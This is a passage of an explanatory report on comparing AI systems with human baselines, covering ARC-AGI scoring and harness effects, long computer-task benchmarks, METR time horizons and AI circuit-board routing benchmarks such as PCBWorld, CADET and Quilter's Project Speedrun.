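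Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule they had found. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples by accident but fails on the new grid. When o3 was given the grids as numbers and could use Python, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers.

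An unintended rule can still be valid, and people might use similar shortcuts if they had to work from numbers, though nobody has tested this. The stated rules suggest that when o3 worked from numbers, its score overstated how often it found the intended concept. With images, the score understated it. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly, so it sometimes identified the rule but got the grid wrong.

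### The average person and the panel

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The foundation tested more than 400 people without special training and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. People as a group therefore score 100%, but the average test-taker scored 60%.

A panel's combined score can be higher than any member's score. Suppose five people try five puzzles, each person solves three, and three people solve each puzzle. Each person scores 60%, so the average is also 60%, but the panel's combined score is 100%. A program that solves four puzzles scores 80%, which is higher than any person's score but lower than the panel's.

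The best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% in a verified test (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and OpenAI has since reported 95% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models score well above the average person but below the panel, because they fail some puzzles that at least two people solved. Neither comparison shows whether the models are superhuman, because neither uses the best individual's score.

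### What "humans solve 100%" means in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and a few possible actions, and must work out without instructions what the actions do and what counts as winning. At release, the best model scored 0.5%, while the ARC Prize Foundation said that humans could solve 100% of the games.

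That 100% describes how the foundation chose the games. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each candidate, and it could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. A game that just one person in five can finish would pass this screen about 62% of the time:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games. These add up to 145 finished attempts out of 342, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. The private games, which decide the official scores, are harder for both people and models, so the average person may well do worse on them.

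The benchmark also measures how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model uses a, then

level score = (h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

Suppose a model matches people on the first two levels, needs twice as many actions on the next two, and fails the last. Its score is

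(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32%,

although it finished four levels out of five. A low score can therefore mean that a model solves most of a game inefficiently.

The baseline h was originally the number of actions the second-best player took. The foundation later changed it to the median among people who completed the level, because one lucky early choice could decide the second-best result. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point. The baseline excludes people who failed the level, so a score of 100% matches a typical successful player, and the average participant would score well below that.

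### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the same private games, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features OpenAI built for its models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and to condense long histories.

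| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra gained far more from keeping its earlier reasoning than from extra reasoning effort. It scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

The same problem had already affected an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to a set-up that discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score with the settings enabled as 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8% rather than three times, so the two scores probably come from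 different sets of games. Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those results come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software designed around the benchmark, which seems sensible. In early tests of one game, a harness that researchers had built by hand raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, so the higher score reflected the researchers' knowledge as well as the model's ability. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

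The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another because the conditions are the same. The Provider Adapter seems closer to the human test, since people playing a game also remember what they were thinking earlier. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games, but it acknowledges that Astra has now passed them.

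The human participants had some disadvantages in this comparison. They received $5 for each game they finished, however many actions they used, so they had little financial reason to use fewer. They also had at most 30 minutes per game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring rule doesn't count a model's internal computation, so a model can think for any length of time before each action. But people cost far less. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while a participant cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

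The result is good evidence that Astra learns these games with fewer actions than a typical successful player. It is weaker evidence that Astra is superhuman at them, since the best players might have done better with a reason to save actions. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and notes that the games, unlike most real problems, have fixed rules and definite endings.

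### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or very similar material, were in a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Keeping the test questions private prevents the simplest form of contamination, but a model can still learn the format from published examples.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier ARC puzzles. The model received grids of numbers, and its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta," the colours ARC uses for those numbers. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. This does not show that it had seen the private answers, but even practice on thousands of similar puzzles would make the test a poorer measure of how it handles something new.

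Targeted practice is less likely to help on ARC-AGI-3, because only 25 of its 135 games are public and the private ones deliberately use different mechanics, but it may still help. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and the model scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this score with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. Training on similar games could explain this pattern, but the two tests may also measure somewhat different skills.

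### Long computer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a test of 108 office tasks done on a computer, most of which involve at least two applications or online services. People take a median of about 1.6 hours per task, rather than the minutes they spend on puzzles and small games. AI agents take more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version of OSWorld.

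Long tasks require much greater reliability at each step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes a 30-step task 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% of the time but a 250-step task only 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of the time. To finish the longer task three times out of four, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right. Real agents notice and repair some mistakes, so this calculation overstates the difficulty, but success on short tasks is still a poor guide to success on long ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialised agents already score close to the maximum on AndroidWorld, a mobile phone test whose tasks are simpler and involve one application.

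OSWorld 2.0 can give a binary score, which counts only finished tasks, or a partial score, which also gives credit for unfinished ones. An agent that completes nine tenths of every task would get 90% on the partial score and zero on the binary one. The binary score may better reflect how useful the agent is to an employer who has to find and finish the missing tenth.

Scores also depend on how the test is set up. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tested an agent that could type commands directly to the operating system, while most of the official baselines could only click and type on the screen. Some tasks also require an answer from the user. In that experiment, the same model ran the agent, played the user and helped score the work, so a blind spot shared across these roles could raise the score.

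The 1.6-hour figure measures how long the work takes people, not how often they get it right. Testers need a human success rate under the same scoring rule to say who leads on OSWorld 2.0, because even skilled office workers might miss a detail in a task that long.

### Success half the time and success four times in five

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses human working time as its scale for measuring them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on tasks mostly from software and research, then tested models on the same tasks. It fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

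For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the 50% horizon was about an hour and the 80% horizon about 15 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so making the task four times shorter made the odds four times better. If the same pattern continued, the chance of success on a task of t minutes would be

p = 60 / (60 + t).

This gives 20% reliability for a four-hour task and 99% reliability for tasks of only about 36 seconds, although the 36-second figure is little more than a guess because it lies so far along the curve. The headline figure of an hour was correct, but anyone who needed dependable work had to give the model much shorter tasks.

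Horizons have grown very quickly since. By May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. METR warned that its tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. Its human times come from people who succeeded, and many of them were new to the project they were working on. In a separate check, METR found that its contractors took at least five times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. A task rated at five hours could therefore take a maintainer an hour or less, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace five hours of a maintainer's work.

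### Better human baselines

ImageNet's human score is a weak baseline because a claim about people in general depended on one annotator. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and argued that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support many claims of superhuman performance. They proposed a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines.

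*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has similar requirements. A report should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and what resources they could use. If it summarises the human and model results differently, for example by giving the best person's score beside the model's average, it should justify the choice. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one was not feasible or appropriate.

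Companies did not consistently meet this standard when it appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria and found noticeable gaps. It suggests that developers could close many of these gaps with little effort by copying one another's best practices.

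## Circuit-board routing on test boards

Recent tests of circuit-board routing compare programs with layouts that engineers had already finished, whereas most benchmarks compare programs with people who took the same test. The same software checks every board, whether a person or a program routed it, so nobody has to judge the results by eye. However, the human baseline is unusual because there is no record of how long the engineers took.

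### Pads, nets and design rules

On a circuit board, copper lines called traces join the components' contacts, which are called pads. A net is a set of pads that must share one signal, such as power or a clock. Many boards have several copper layers, and a trace can pass between them through a metal-plated hole called a via. Traces of different nets cannot cross on the same layer, so one must go around the other or change layers.

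A design-rule check is software that searches a layout for errors, such as a missing connection, a trace of the wrong width, or traces of different nets that are too close together. The routing tests in this section all use KiCad, an open-source design program with 62 types of check. The boards come from the PCBWorld benchmark by Song and colleagues, who count failures of 38 of these checks as errors. A single error can make a board unfit to manufacture, so the main score is the clean-pass rate, the share of boards with every connection made and no errors.

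Among boards without errors, shorter traces and fewer vias are better, because they usually mean less signal delay and lower cost. The routing problem is therefore to

minimise λ₁ × (wire length) + λ₂ × (number of vias), subject to zero violations.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of each penalty. Song and colleagues mostly used 0.002 per millimetre and 0.1 per via, so one via adds the same penalty as 50 mm of copper. With those weights, a 60 mm detour on one layer has a penalty of 0.12, while a 20 mm route with two vias has one of 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24, so the detour is better.

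### Lee's maze search

In 1961, C. Y. Lee published a method for finding a path between two points on a grid, and autorouters still use methods derived from it. The grid below shows one layer of a made-up board. Net B already occupies three cells in the middle column, and the program has to connect the two pads of net A, which are at opposite ends of row 3.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
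|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 2 | B | 6 | 7 |
| **Row 3** | A (0) | 1 | B | 7 | A (8) |
| **Row 4** | 1 | 2 | B | 8 | |

The program labels the starting pad 0, the free cells next to it 1, the free cells next to those 2, and so on, so the numbers spread like a wave around obstacles. Here the wave goes over the top of B and reaches the other pad at 8. The program then traces back from 8 to a neighbouring 7, then to a 6, and so on down to 0, and lays copper along that path.

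Each label is the cell's distance from the start, so the path is always a shortest one. If the wave runs out of free cells before it reaches the other pad, no path exists on that grid with the copper already in place.

The method is reliable but slow on a fine grid. A 50 mm square board has 250,000 cells per layer if each cell is 0.1 mm wide. Many later routers use A* search, which adds to each label an estimate of the remaining distance and explores the cells with the lowest totals first.

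### When one route blocks another

Lee's search routes one connection at a time, regardless of those still to come. If the program had routed A before B, A's shortest path would have run straight along row 3 in four steps, cutting the board in two. B's pads are in rows 2 and 4, on opposite sides of that path, so a wave from the upper pad would have filled the top two rows without reaching the lower pad.

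Rip-up-and-reroute is the usual remedy. The program removes A, routes B in two steps, then routes A again around B in eight. A is now twice as long, but both nets are complete. On a board with two layers, B could instead pass underneath A, using two vias.

Routers can't try every order of connecting the nets, because the medium boards in PCBWorld have up to 42 nets, which can be routed in more than 10⁵¹ orders. They therefore follow rules of thumb and limit how often they start again. In PCBWorld's tests, the open-source autorouter Freerouting could make up to ten passes over a board, removing and redrawing traces. Another autorouter, OrthoRoute, temporarily lets nets share the same space, then raises the penalty for using the shared places until the nets spread out.

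### A learned router against Freerouting

PCBWorld, released in July 2026, includes 679 real boards from a public collection. Song and colleagues sorted them into small boards (6 to 31 pads), medium boards (31 to 100) and large boards (101 to 2,103). They tested routers on 99 small and 10 medium boards.

PCBWorld's learned router works through KiCad's drawing commands. It chooses a net, a starting point and a point to draw towards, and whether to go around existing traces or push them aside. KiCad then works out the exact path. Earlier learned routers moved one grid cell at a time, so a finer grid meant a much longer sequence of decisions. On simple artificial boards with a 200 × 200 grid, the PCBWorld router finished every board cleanly, while two routers of the earlier type finished none.

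The router learned by reinforcement learning on 10,000 artificial boards, none with more than 21 pads. Its reward included a penalty for design-rule errors:

penalty = 3 ln(1 + x/2) + Σ ln(1 + xᵢ/2),

where x is the number of nets with at least one error and xᵢ is the number of errors on net i. The first error on a clean board costs 4 × ln(1.5) ≈ 1.62, as much as 810 mm of copper. A second error on the same net adds only 0.29. The training therefore gives the largest reward for removing the last error, which is what turns a failed board into a clean pass.

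Song and colleagues also gave the drawing commands to several LLMs that had no special training in routing. Their headline results count the best of five attempts at each board, but they also report the average for single attempts:

| Router | Small, best of five | Small, single run | Medium, best of five | Medium, single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freerouting | 80% | 75% | 78% | 64% |
| Learned router | 86% | 68% | 45% | 21% |
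| Learned router without automatic finishing | 94% | 81% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 65% | 42% | 0% | 0% |

The standard learned router beat Freerouting on small boards only when it had five attempts. In single runs it lost, 68% to 75%. A version trained without KiCad's command for automatically completing a connection beat Freerouting on small boards both in single runs and with five attempts. On medium boards, Freerouting was well ahead in both comparisons.

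Allowing five attempts is reasonable because the design-rule check can identify a clean board without human help. Extra attempts help less when a router keeps failing on the same boards. If the standard learned router had a 68% chance of success on every small board, five independent attempts would produce at least one clean pass more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 86%, so some boards were much harder for it than others.

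The LLM agents depended heavily on feedback. When GPT-5.4 could check the board after every command, it passed 65% of small boards in the best-of-five test. When it had to write all its commands in advance, it passed 19%, and when it wrote the copper directly into the board file, it passed 2%.

PCBWorld has commands for deleting traces, but Song and colleagues did not let either kind of agent use them, partly to keep the list of commands short. Freerouting could rip up traces, while the agents could only push them aside. On one small board, the LLM agent succeeded when it started with one net and failed when it started with another. Some of Freerouting's lead may therefore come from being able to undo a bad start.

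### Learning from worked examples

The training boards were another likely weakness, since they were much smaller and emptier than real medium boards. Finished layouts are also of limited use for training because they do not show the steps that produced them. In *CADET*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems by generating 100,000 more realistic boards, each with a list of commands that routes it.

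The generator adds one pad at a time. After placing a pad, it searches for KiCad commands that connect the pad to its net without an error. If it finds none, it tries the pad in other places and eventually skips it. This way, it builds the board and a routing solution together. At the end, it replays all the commands from an empty board and discards the board if the result has errors.

The router first learned to imitate these commands, then improved by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo also began by imitation, but it learned from human games, while a program produced the router's examples. In single runs on 141 medium boards, the clean-pass rate was 43.1% with imitation alone, 38.0% with reinforcement learning alone, and 67.2% with both.

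| Router, single run | Medium (141 boards) | Small (99 boards) |
|---|---|---|
| CADET | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Freerouting | 65.6% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra agent | 56.0% | 83.8% |
| KiCadRoutingTools, an open-source autorouter | 27.7% | 69.7% |

CADET's lead on medium boards is about two boards out of 141, which suggests that a learned router has caught up with Freerouting at this size. CADET took about a third of the time, averaging 15.5 seconds per board compared with Freerouting's 45.6. With the best of three attempts, which took about as long as one Freerouting run, CADET reached 79.8%. That is useful to anyone with a fixed amount of computer time, but the PCBWorld results show that Freerouting also improves with repeated runs. CADET's best-of-three boards had more than twice as many vias as Freerouting's.

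GPT-6 Astra's 56.0% is a large advance on GPT-5.4, which passed none of PCBWorld's ten medium boards. However, scores from separate papers are only roughly comparable. Freerouting, for example, scored 82.1% on the small boards in the CADET tests and 75% in PCBWorld's single runs, even though both tests used 99 boards from the same set.

### Separating the plan from the drawing

An LLM that chooses every command has to handle the whole board and the details of each trace at once. PCBRouteAgent, which Zhang and colleagues built on PCBWorld, splits this work between a planner that decides roughly where each connection should go and an executor that draws it with KiCad.

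A script makes the first plan without an LLM. For each net, it finds the set of links that joins all the pads with the least estimated length. If three pads are 3, 4 and 6 mm apart, it keeps the 3 mm and 4 mm links and drops the 6 mm one. It puts the nets with the shortest total length first. It then gives each link a corridor, which is a rectangle around both pads with a 1.5 mm margin. If the pads are on different layers, it also marks an area near the midpoint for a via.

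The executor tries to draw each connection inside its corridor. If something is in the way, the executor can go around the obstacle, push other traces aside, aim for a different point or start from another pad in the same connected group. If all this fails, it undoes its changes to the board and records where the trace got stuck and what blocked it.

The LLM takes part only at this stage. It receives pictures of the original board, exact coordinates and the record of failures, and it changes the affected parts of the plan. It can move a corridor, add a place for a via or change the order of the nets. The executor then tries again, and this repeats until the board is complete or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

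The table shows clean-pass rates for one scored layout per board, except that Freerouting's small- and medium-board scores are averages of single runs.

| Layout | Small (99 boards) | Medium (10) | Large (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human design | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.9% | 100% | 40% |
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model | 92.9% | 80% | 10% |
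| PCBRouteAgent without an LLM | 53.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Freerouting | 75% | 64% | 30% |

The medium-board result is not strictly a first attempt, because Zhang and colleagues repeated requests when the model's response failed. They also ran a step to repair the angles of the finished traces, which kept a change only if the connections, errors and wire length got no worse.

The division of work helped. PCBWorld's command-by-command agent, using the same model, Haiku 5.5, passed 34.3% of small boards and no medium ones. It made 22,529 requests to the model over 247 real and artificial boards, while PCBRouteAgent made 172 and needed none for most of the artificial boards.

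The LLM also helped, although the version without one still made 83.1% of the connections on large boards. It may have helped partly because the executor can change layers only where the plan includes a via. On medium boards, adding Opus raised the average number of vias from 0.9 to 4.0, which suggests that much of its contribution was finding places to change layers. Zhang and colleagues did not test a scripted replacement for this step, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires an LLM.

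### Why large boards still fail

On the ten large boards, PCBRouteAgent with Opus made 94.9% of the connections but finished only four boards. Each large board needs about 118 connections, so small failure rates per connection compound, as they do over the steps of a long computer task. If failures were independent, an agent that made each connection with 99% reliability would finish about 31% of such boards.

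One badly placed trace can block several others, so the failures are not independent. Zhang and colleagues describe a board on which the agent made 70 of 83 connections. The agent had routed a sensor's power supply before the sensor's clock and data lines. Those lines first got stuck among the crowded pads of the controller chip. When the planner moved them to another layer, they got past the pads but ran into the power trace at the other end.

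This is the problem of nets A and B on a larger scale. The agent removed its unfinished attempts but kept the power trace, because its repairs are designed to preserve connections that already work. The human layout used different paths and layers to complete the board. Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving space around crowded pads, routing the connections with the fewest alternatives first, and revisiting earlier routes more readily.

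### How solid the human lead is

Humans score 100% on small and medium boards because Song and colleagues kept only boards with clean layouts, 679 of 1,182. Many rejected boards came from older versions of KiCad with different default rules, so a rejection doesn't prove that the engineer made a mistake. The team relaxed some of the newer rules to allow for this. Because the boards were filtered this way, nobody has measured how often engineers succeed on boards like these.

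By the same rule, all ten large boards should have passed, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why one failed. Since the other nine were clean, the reported averages imply that the failed board had all 88 errors and only about 38% of its connections. An engineer is unlikely to have published such a board as finished work, so a fault in how the test stored or scored it seems more likely. For example, the board may have relied on large filled areas of copper to connect its pads, which PCBWorld's agents cannot see or draw.

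The comparison also leaves out time and effort. An engineer could have spent days on a board, running the check and correcting errors until none remained, while PCBRouteAgent with Haiku spent less than nine minutes on an average large board. The 90% and 40% figures therefore compare finished human work with a short automatic attempt, and do not measure what an engineer could do in nine minutes. They also do not measure what the best engineers can do, since the boards come from open-source projects and companies rarely release their own.

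The engineers could also move a component if its connections would not fit, while the routers had to accept the placement. But the routers started from a placement known to work, which an engineer with a new design does not have. *OmniLayout* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on placement, using 1,681 industrial-grade layouts, and found weak geometric reasoning and placements that made routing difficult. Success at routing therefore does not mean that a program can lay out a whole board.

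Ten boards are too few for a precise comparison. The agent leads Freerouting on large boards by only one board. The human lead of five boards is better supported. Only one human layout failed, so at most one board can have passed only in the agent's version. Therefore, either five boards passed only in the human version and none only in the agent's, or the counts were six and one. If each such board were equally likely to favour either side, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the humans would be 1/32 (3%) in the first case and 8/128 (6%) in the second.

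The agent's perfect score on the ten medium boards calls for the same caution, because a router with a 75% chance of passing each board would pass all ten about 6% of the time. Running PCBRouteAgent on CADET's 141 medium boards would give a much better estimate of its pass rate.

### What a clean pass can miss

A differential pair is two traces that carry opposite versions of the same signal. Engineers usually run them side by side, with a controlled gap and nearly equal lengths, so that interference affects both in the same way and the receiver can cancel it. On one medium board, the original layout ran the two USB data lines this way, each 30.25 mm long. PCBRouteAgent routed them separately, with lengths of 34.03 mm and 36.49 mm, and still got a clean pass.

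KiCad can check the gap and length difference of a pair, but the planner's input did not identify these two nets as a pair. The board may still work because it uses full-speed USB, which sends 12 million bits a second. At that rate, the extra 2.5 mm delays one signal by much less than a thousandth of the time each bit takes. A faster connection would leave less room for error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that only electrical testing could show whether this connection is reliable.

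The usual measures of quality do not settle the matter either. On the ten medium boards, the agent used an average of 591.6 mm of copper and 4.0 vias, compared with 570.3 mm and 6.7 vias in the human layouts. With PCBWorld's weights, that gives

agent: 0.002 × 591.6 + 0.1 × 4.0 ≈ 1.58
human: 0.002 × 570.3 + 0.1 × 6.7 ≈ 1.81.

The agent's boards score better on this formula, but the engineers were not trying to minimise it. Some of their extra vias may have served a purpose that the formula doesn't measure, such as keeping a pair of traces together.

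### Where people still lead

On small boards, people beat PCBRouteAgent by five boards out of 99, but the test set guaranteed a perfect human score. On the ten medium boards tested, people had no lead in clean passes. Their medium boards may still be better electrically, as the USB example suggests, but the benchmark does not measure this.

People remain clearly ahead on large boards, and the test probably understates their lead. All ten boards had two copper layers, while PCBWorld's 292 large boards include some with eight layers and as many as 451 nets. CADET's tests also stopped at two layers and 100 pads. But automatic routers may be stronger than these results suggest, since Freerouting ran with mostly default settings and none of the papers tested a commercial autorouter.

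## Circuit-board and chip layout in engineering practice

A circuit board can pass a design-rule check and still be unfit for its job. PCBRouteAgent, for example, routed USB lines separately, which might not have worked on a faster connection. Engineers also want a board that stays cool, emits and picks up little electrical noise, is cheap to make and can be repaired, but they rarely write all of these requirements down.

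### What engineers want beyond legal connections

Signals have to arrive on time and in a shape that the receiving chip can read, which engineers call signal integrity. A memory chip receives many bits side by side, so their traces need nearly equal delays. Engineers lengthen the shorter traces by adding bends, but equal lengths are not enough, because vias also delay a signal. *Cleaning Up* (2025), by Quilter, which sells automatic layout software, reports a delay of 18 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for each pair of vias on one of the company's computer boards. A signal travels about 0.15 mm per picosecond on a typical board, so two extra vias delay it as much as 2.7 mm of extra trace would. Each memory line on Quilter's board carried three billion bits a second, so each bit lasted 333 picoseconds and the two vias delayed it by about 5% of that time.

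Traces that carry power waste some of it as heat, because copper has resistance:

R = ρ × length / (width × thickness),

where ρ is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres for copper. A trace 100 mm long, 1 mm wide and 0.035 mm thick has a resistance of about 0.05 ohms. A current of 2 amps loses 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 volts along it and produces 2² × 0.05 = 0.2 watts of heat. That loss hardly matters on a 12-volt supply, but it is a tenth of a 1-volt supply for a processor. Doubling the width halves both the loss and the heat, but takes space from other traces. An industry standard, IPC-2152, relates current and trace width to temperature rise, and Ben Jordan of Quilter told the trade magazine I-Connect007 that the company's software draws on it.

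Noise depends heavily on where the parts are. A switching converter changes one voltage into another by turning a current on and off quickly, which causes interference. Engineers put its inductor right beside it to keep the current's path short, and keep both away from sensitive analogue circuits. They also use fewer layers and avoid very fine traces to save money, and leave test points and room for a soldering iron so that the board can be repaired.

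Engineers can turn many of these wishes into rules or simulations. Cadence, a large supplier of design software, launched a board-design system called AuraStack in July 2026. Verdict's *Cadence launches agentic AI platform AuraStack AI Super Agent* lists signal integrity, power, heat, vibration and metal fatigue among the things the system analyses. Cadence claims a 15-fold gain in productivity, but neither that estimate nor the list of features shows how AuraStack's layouts compare with an engineer's.

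Other design preferences involve trade-offs that depend on what the board is for. A larger copper area for power reduces voltage loss but leaves less room for signals, and the margin needed depends on the product. An engineer could write down a preference for every such case, but this might take longer than drawing the traces.

### Why engineers distrust autorouters

A traditional autorouter completes the connections according to its rules and ignores everything else. Its output can look finished and still need so much correction that routing by hand would have been quicker. LaRont (2026) writes in *When Layout Learns* that automated layout has for decades had a reputation designers "would rather forget."

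Engineers who use autorouters usually guide them. They place the important components themselves, route the most sensitive connections by hand and lock them. They then set trace widths and gaps for each group of nets, mark areas the router must avoid, and let it connect the rest. Afterwards they inspect the result and redo the parts they dislike. The benchmark routers in PCBWorld had much less such guidance, so those tests are weak evidence of how well an engineer and an autorouter work together.

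### Project Speedrun

The best-documented example of such a partnership is Project Speedrun, which Quilter announced in December 2025. The company recreated a small computer built around NXP's i.MX 8M Mini processor. The computer has 843 parts on two boards. One is a small module with the processor and memory, and the other is a baseboard with connectors for networking, sound, video and so on. According to Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), professional designers quoted 428 hours to lay out both boards by hand, while Quilter's engineers spent 38.5 hours cleaning up the software's layouts.

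People had already made many of the decisions. NXP had designed the circuit and chosen the parts, and Quilter kept NXP's schematic. The engineers drew the outline of the baseboard and fixed the positions of its connectors, buttons and mounting holes. They grouped the other parts and decided roughly where each group would go. They also labelled the power nets, checked the software's list of differential pairs, and chose the number and thickness of the copper layers.

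The module was harder, and people did more of the work on it. Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) explains that the engineers copied the placement of the module's parts from the original human design. They also drew some of the traces leading out from under the chips with the most densely packed contacts.

| | Baseboard | Processor module |
|---|---|---|
| Placement of parts | Software, within a human floor plan | Copied from the human design |
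| Routing done by hand beforehand | None reported | Part of the routing out from under dense chips |
| Computing time for the chosen layout | 27 hours | 15 hours |
| Connections completed | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Narrowest traces and gaps | 0.09 mm | 0.05 mm |
| Human clean-up | 12 hours | 26.5 hours |
| Quotation for manual layout | 238 hours | 190 hours |

Neither layout would have counted as a clean pass in PCBWorld, since each was missing more than 1% of its connections. Both were still useful, because an engineer can finish a nearly complete board. A benchmark that counts only finished boards can therefore understate how much time a router saves.

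The software also needed finer traces on the module than people had used, and on this measure the human layout was clearly better. The narrowest traces in the human design were about 0.08 mm. At a similar width, the software completed only about 96% of the connections, so Quilter allowed it to use traces as narrow as 0.05 mm. The manufacturer, Sierra Circuits, could make traces that fine, but Quilter (2025) reports that this required a more advanced process and took longer.

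The engineers spent most of the clean-up on requirements that the software did not account for or had handled differently from them. Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) says that the engineers enlarged the copper areas for power because they wanted more margin. They also had to readjust the lengths of many traces because the software had left out the delay from vias. On the baseboard, they moved an inductor next to its converter, which meant shifting several neighbouring parts. Quilter plans to add via delay to its software, and any preference it can record as a rule should need less correction next time.

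### How much time the project saved

The headline comparison is 428 hours to 38.5, or about 11 to 1. All the figures come from Quilter, and the 428 hours are a quotation for work that nobody did. A quotation may include a margin for unexpected problems, and another designer might have quoted less. In a better test, an experienced engineer would have laid out the same boards from the same starting files, and a third party would have timed both sides.

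The 38.5 hours are also less than the total human work. They add up the two clean-up times, 12 and 26.5 hours, and leave out file preparation and earlier manual routing, although Quilter's *Download Project Speedrun Design Files* describes them as the engineers' time "end-to-end". Leaving out preparation may be fair, since a human layout engineer would also need a clear schematic and a list of constraints. But the module's quotation was for a complete manual layout, while Quilter started with a finished placement and some finished routing.

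The baseboard gives the better comparison because the software placed and routed more than 500 of its parts. Its ratio is 238 / 12, or about 20 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 for the module. Even if preparing the baseboard had taken another 40 hours that the quotation did not cover, the ratio would be 238 / 52, or about 4.6 to 1. The saving looks real for this board, though its size is uncertain.

PCD&F's announcement *Quilter AI Tool Lays Out Complete Computer Design in Less Than Week* claims that the software did 98% of the placement, routing and physical checks in 27 hours. That figure matches the time for the baseboard alone, and the software did not place the module's parts. The claim of less than a week also leaves out development time. Early attempts at the module completed only 60% to 70% of the connections, and Quilter (2025) describes improving the software between nightly runs until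 it did well enough. A customer with a new board would get the improved software but might run into problems that nobody had fixed yet.

In a guide to evaluating its software, Quilter advises customers to record preparation, computing, review and clean-up times separately. Project Speedrun would be much easier to judge if the company had published all four. It did release the files it gave the software, the software's raw layouts and the final boards, so outsiders can at least see what the engineers changed.

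### What it means that Linux booted first time

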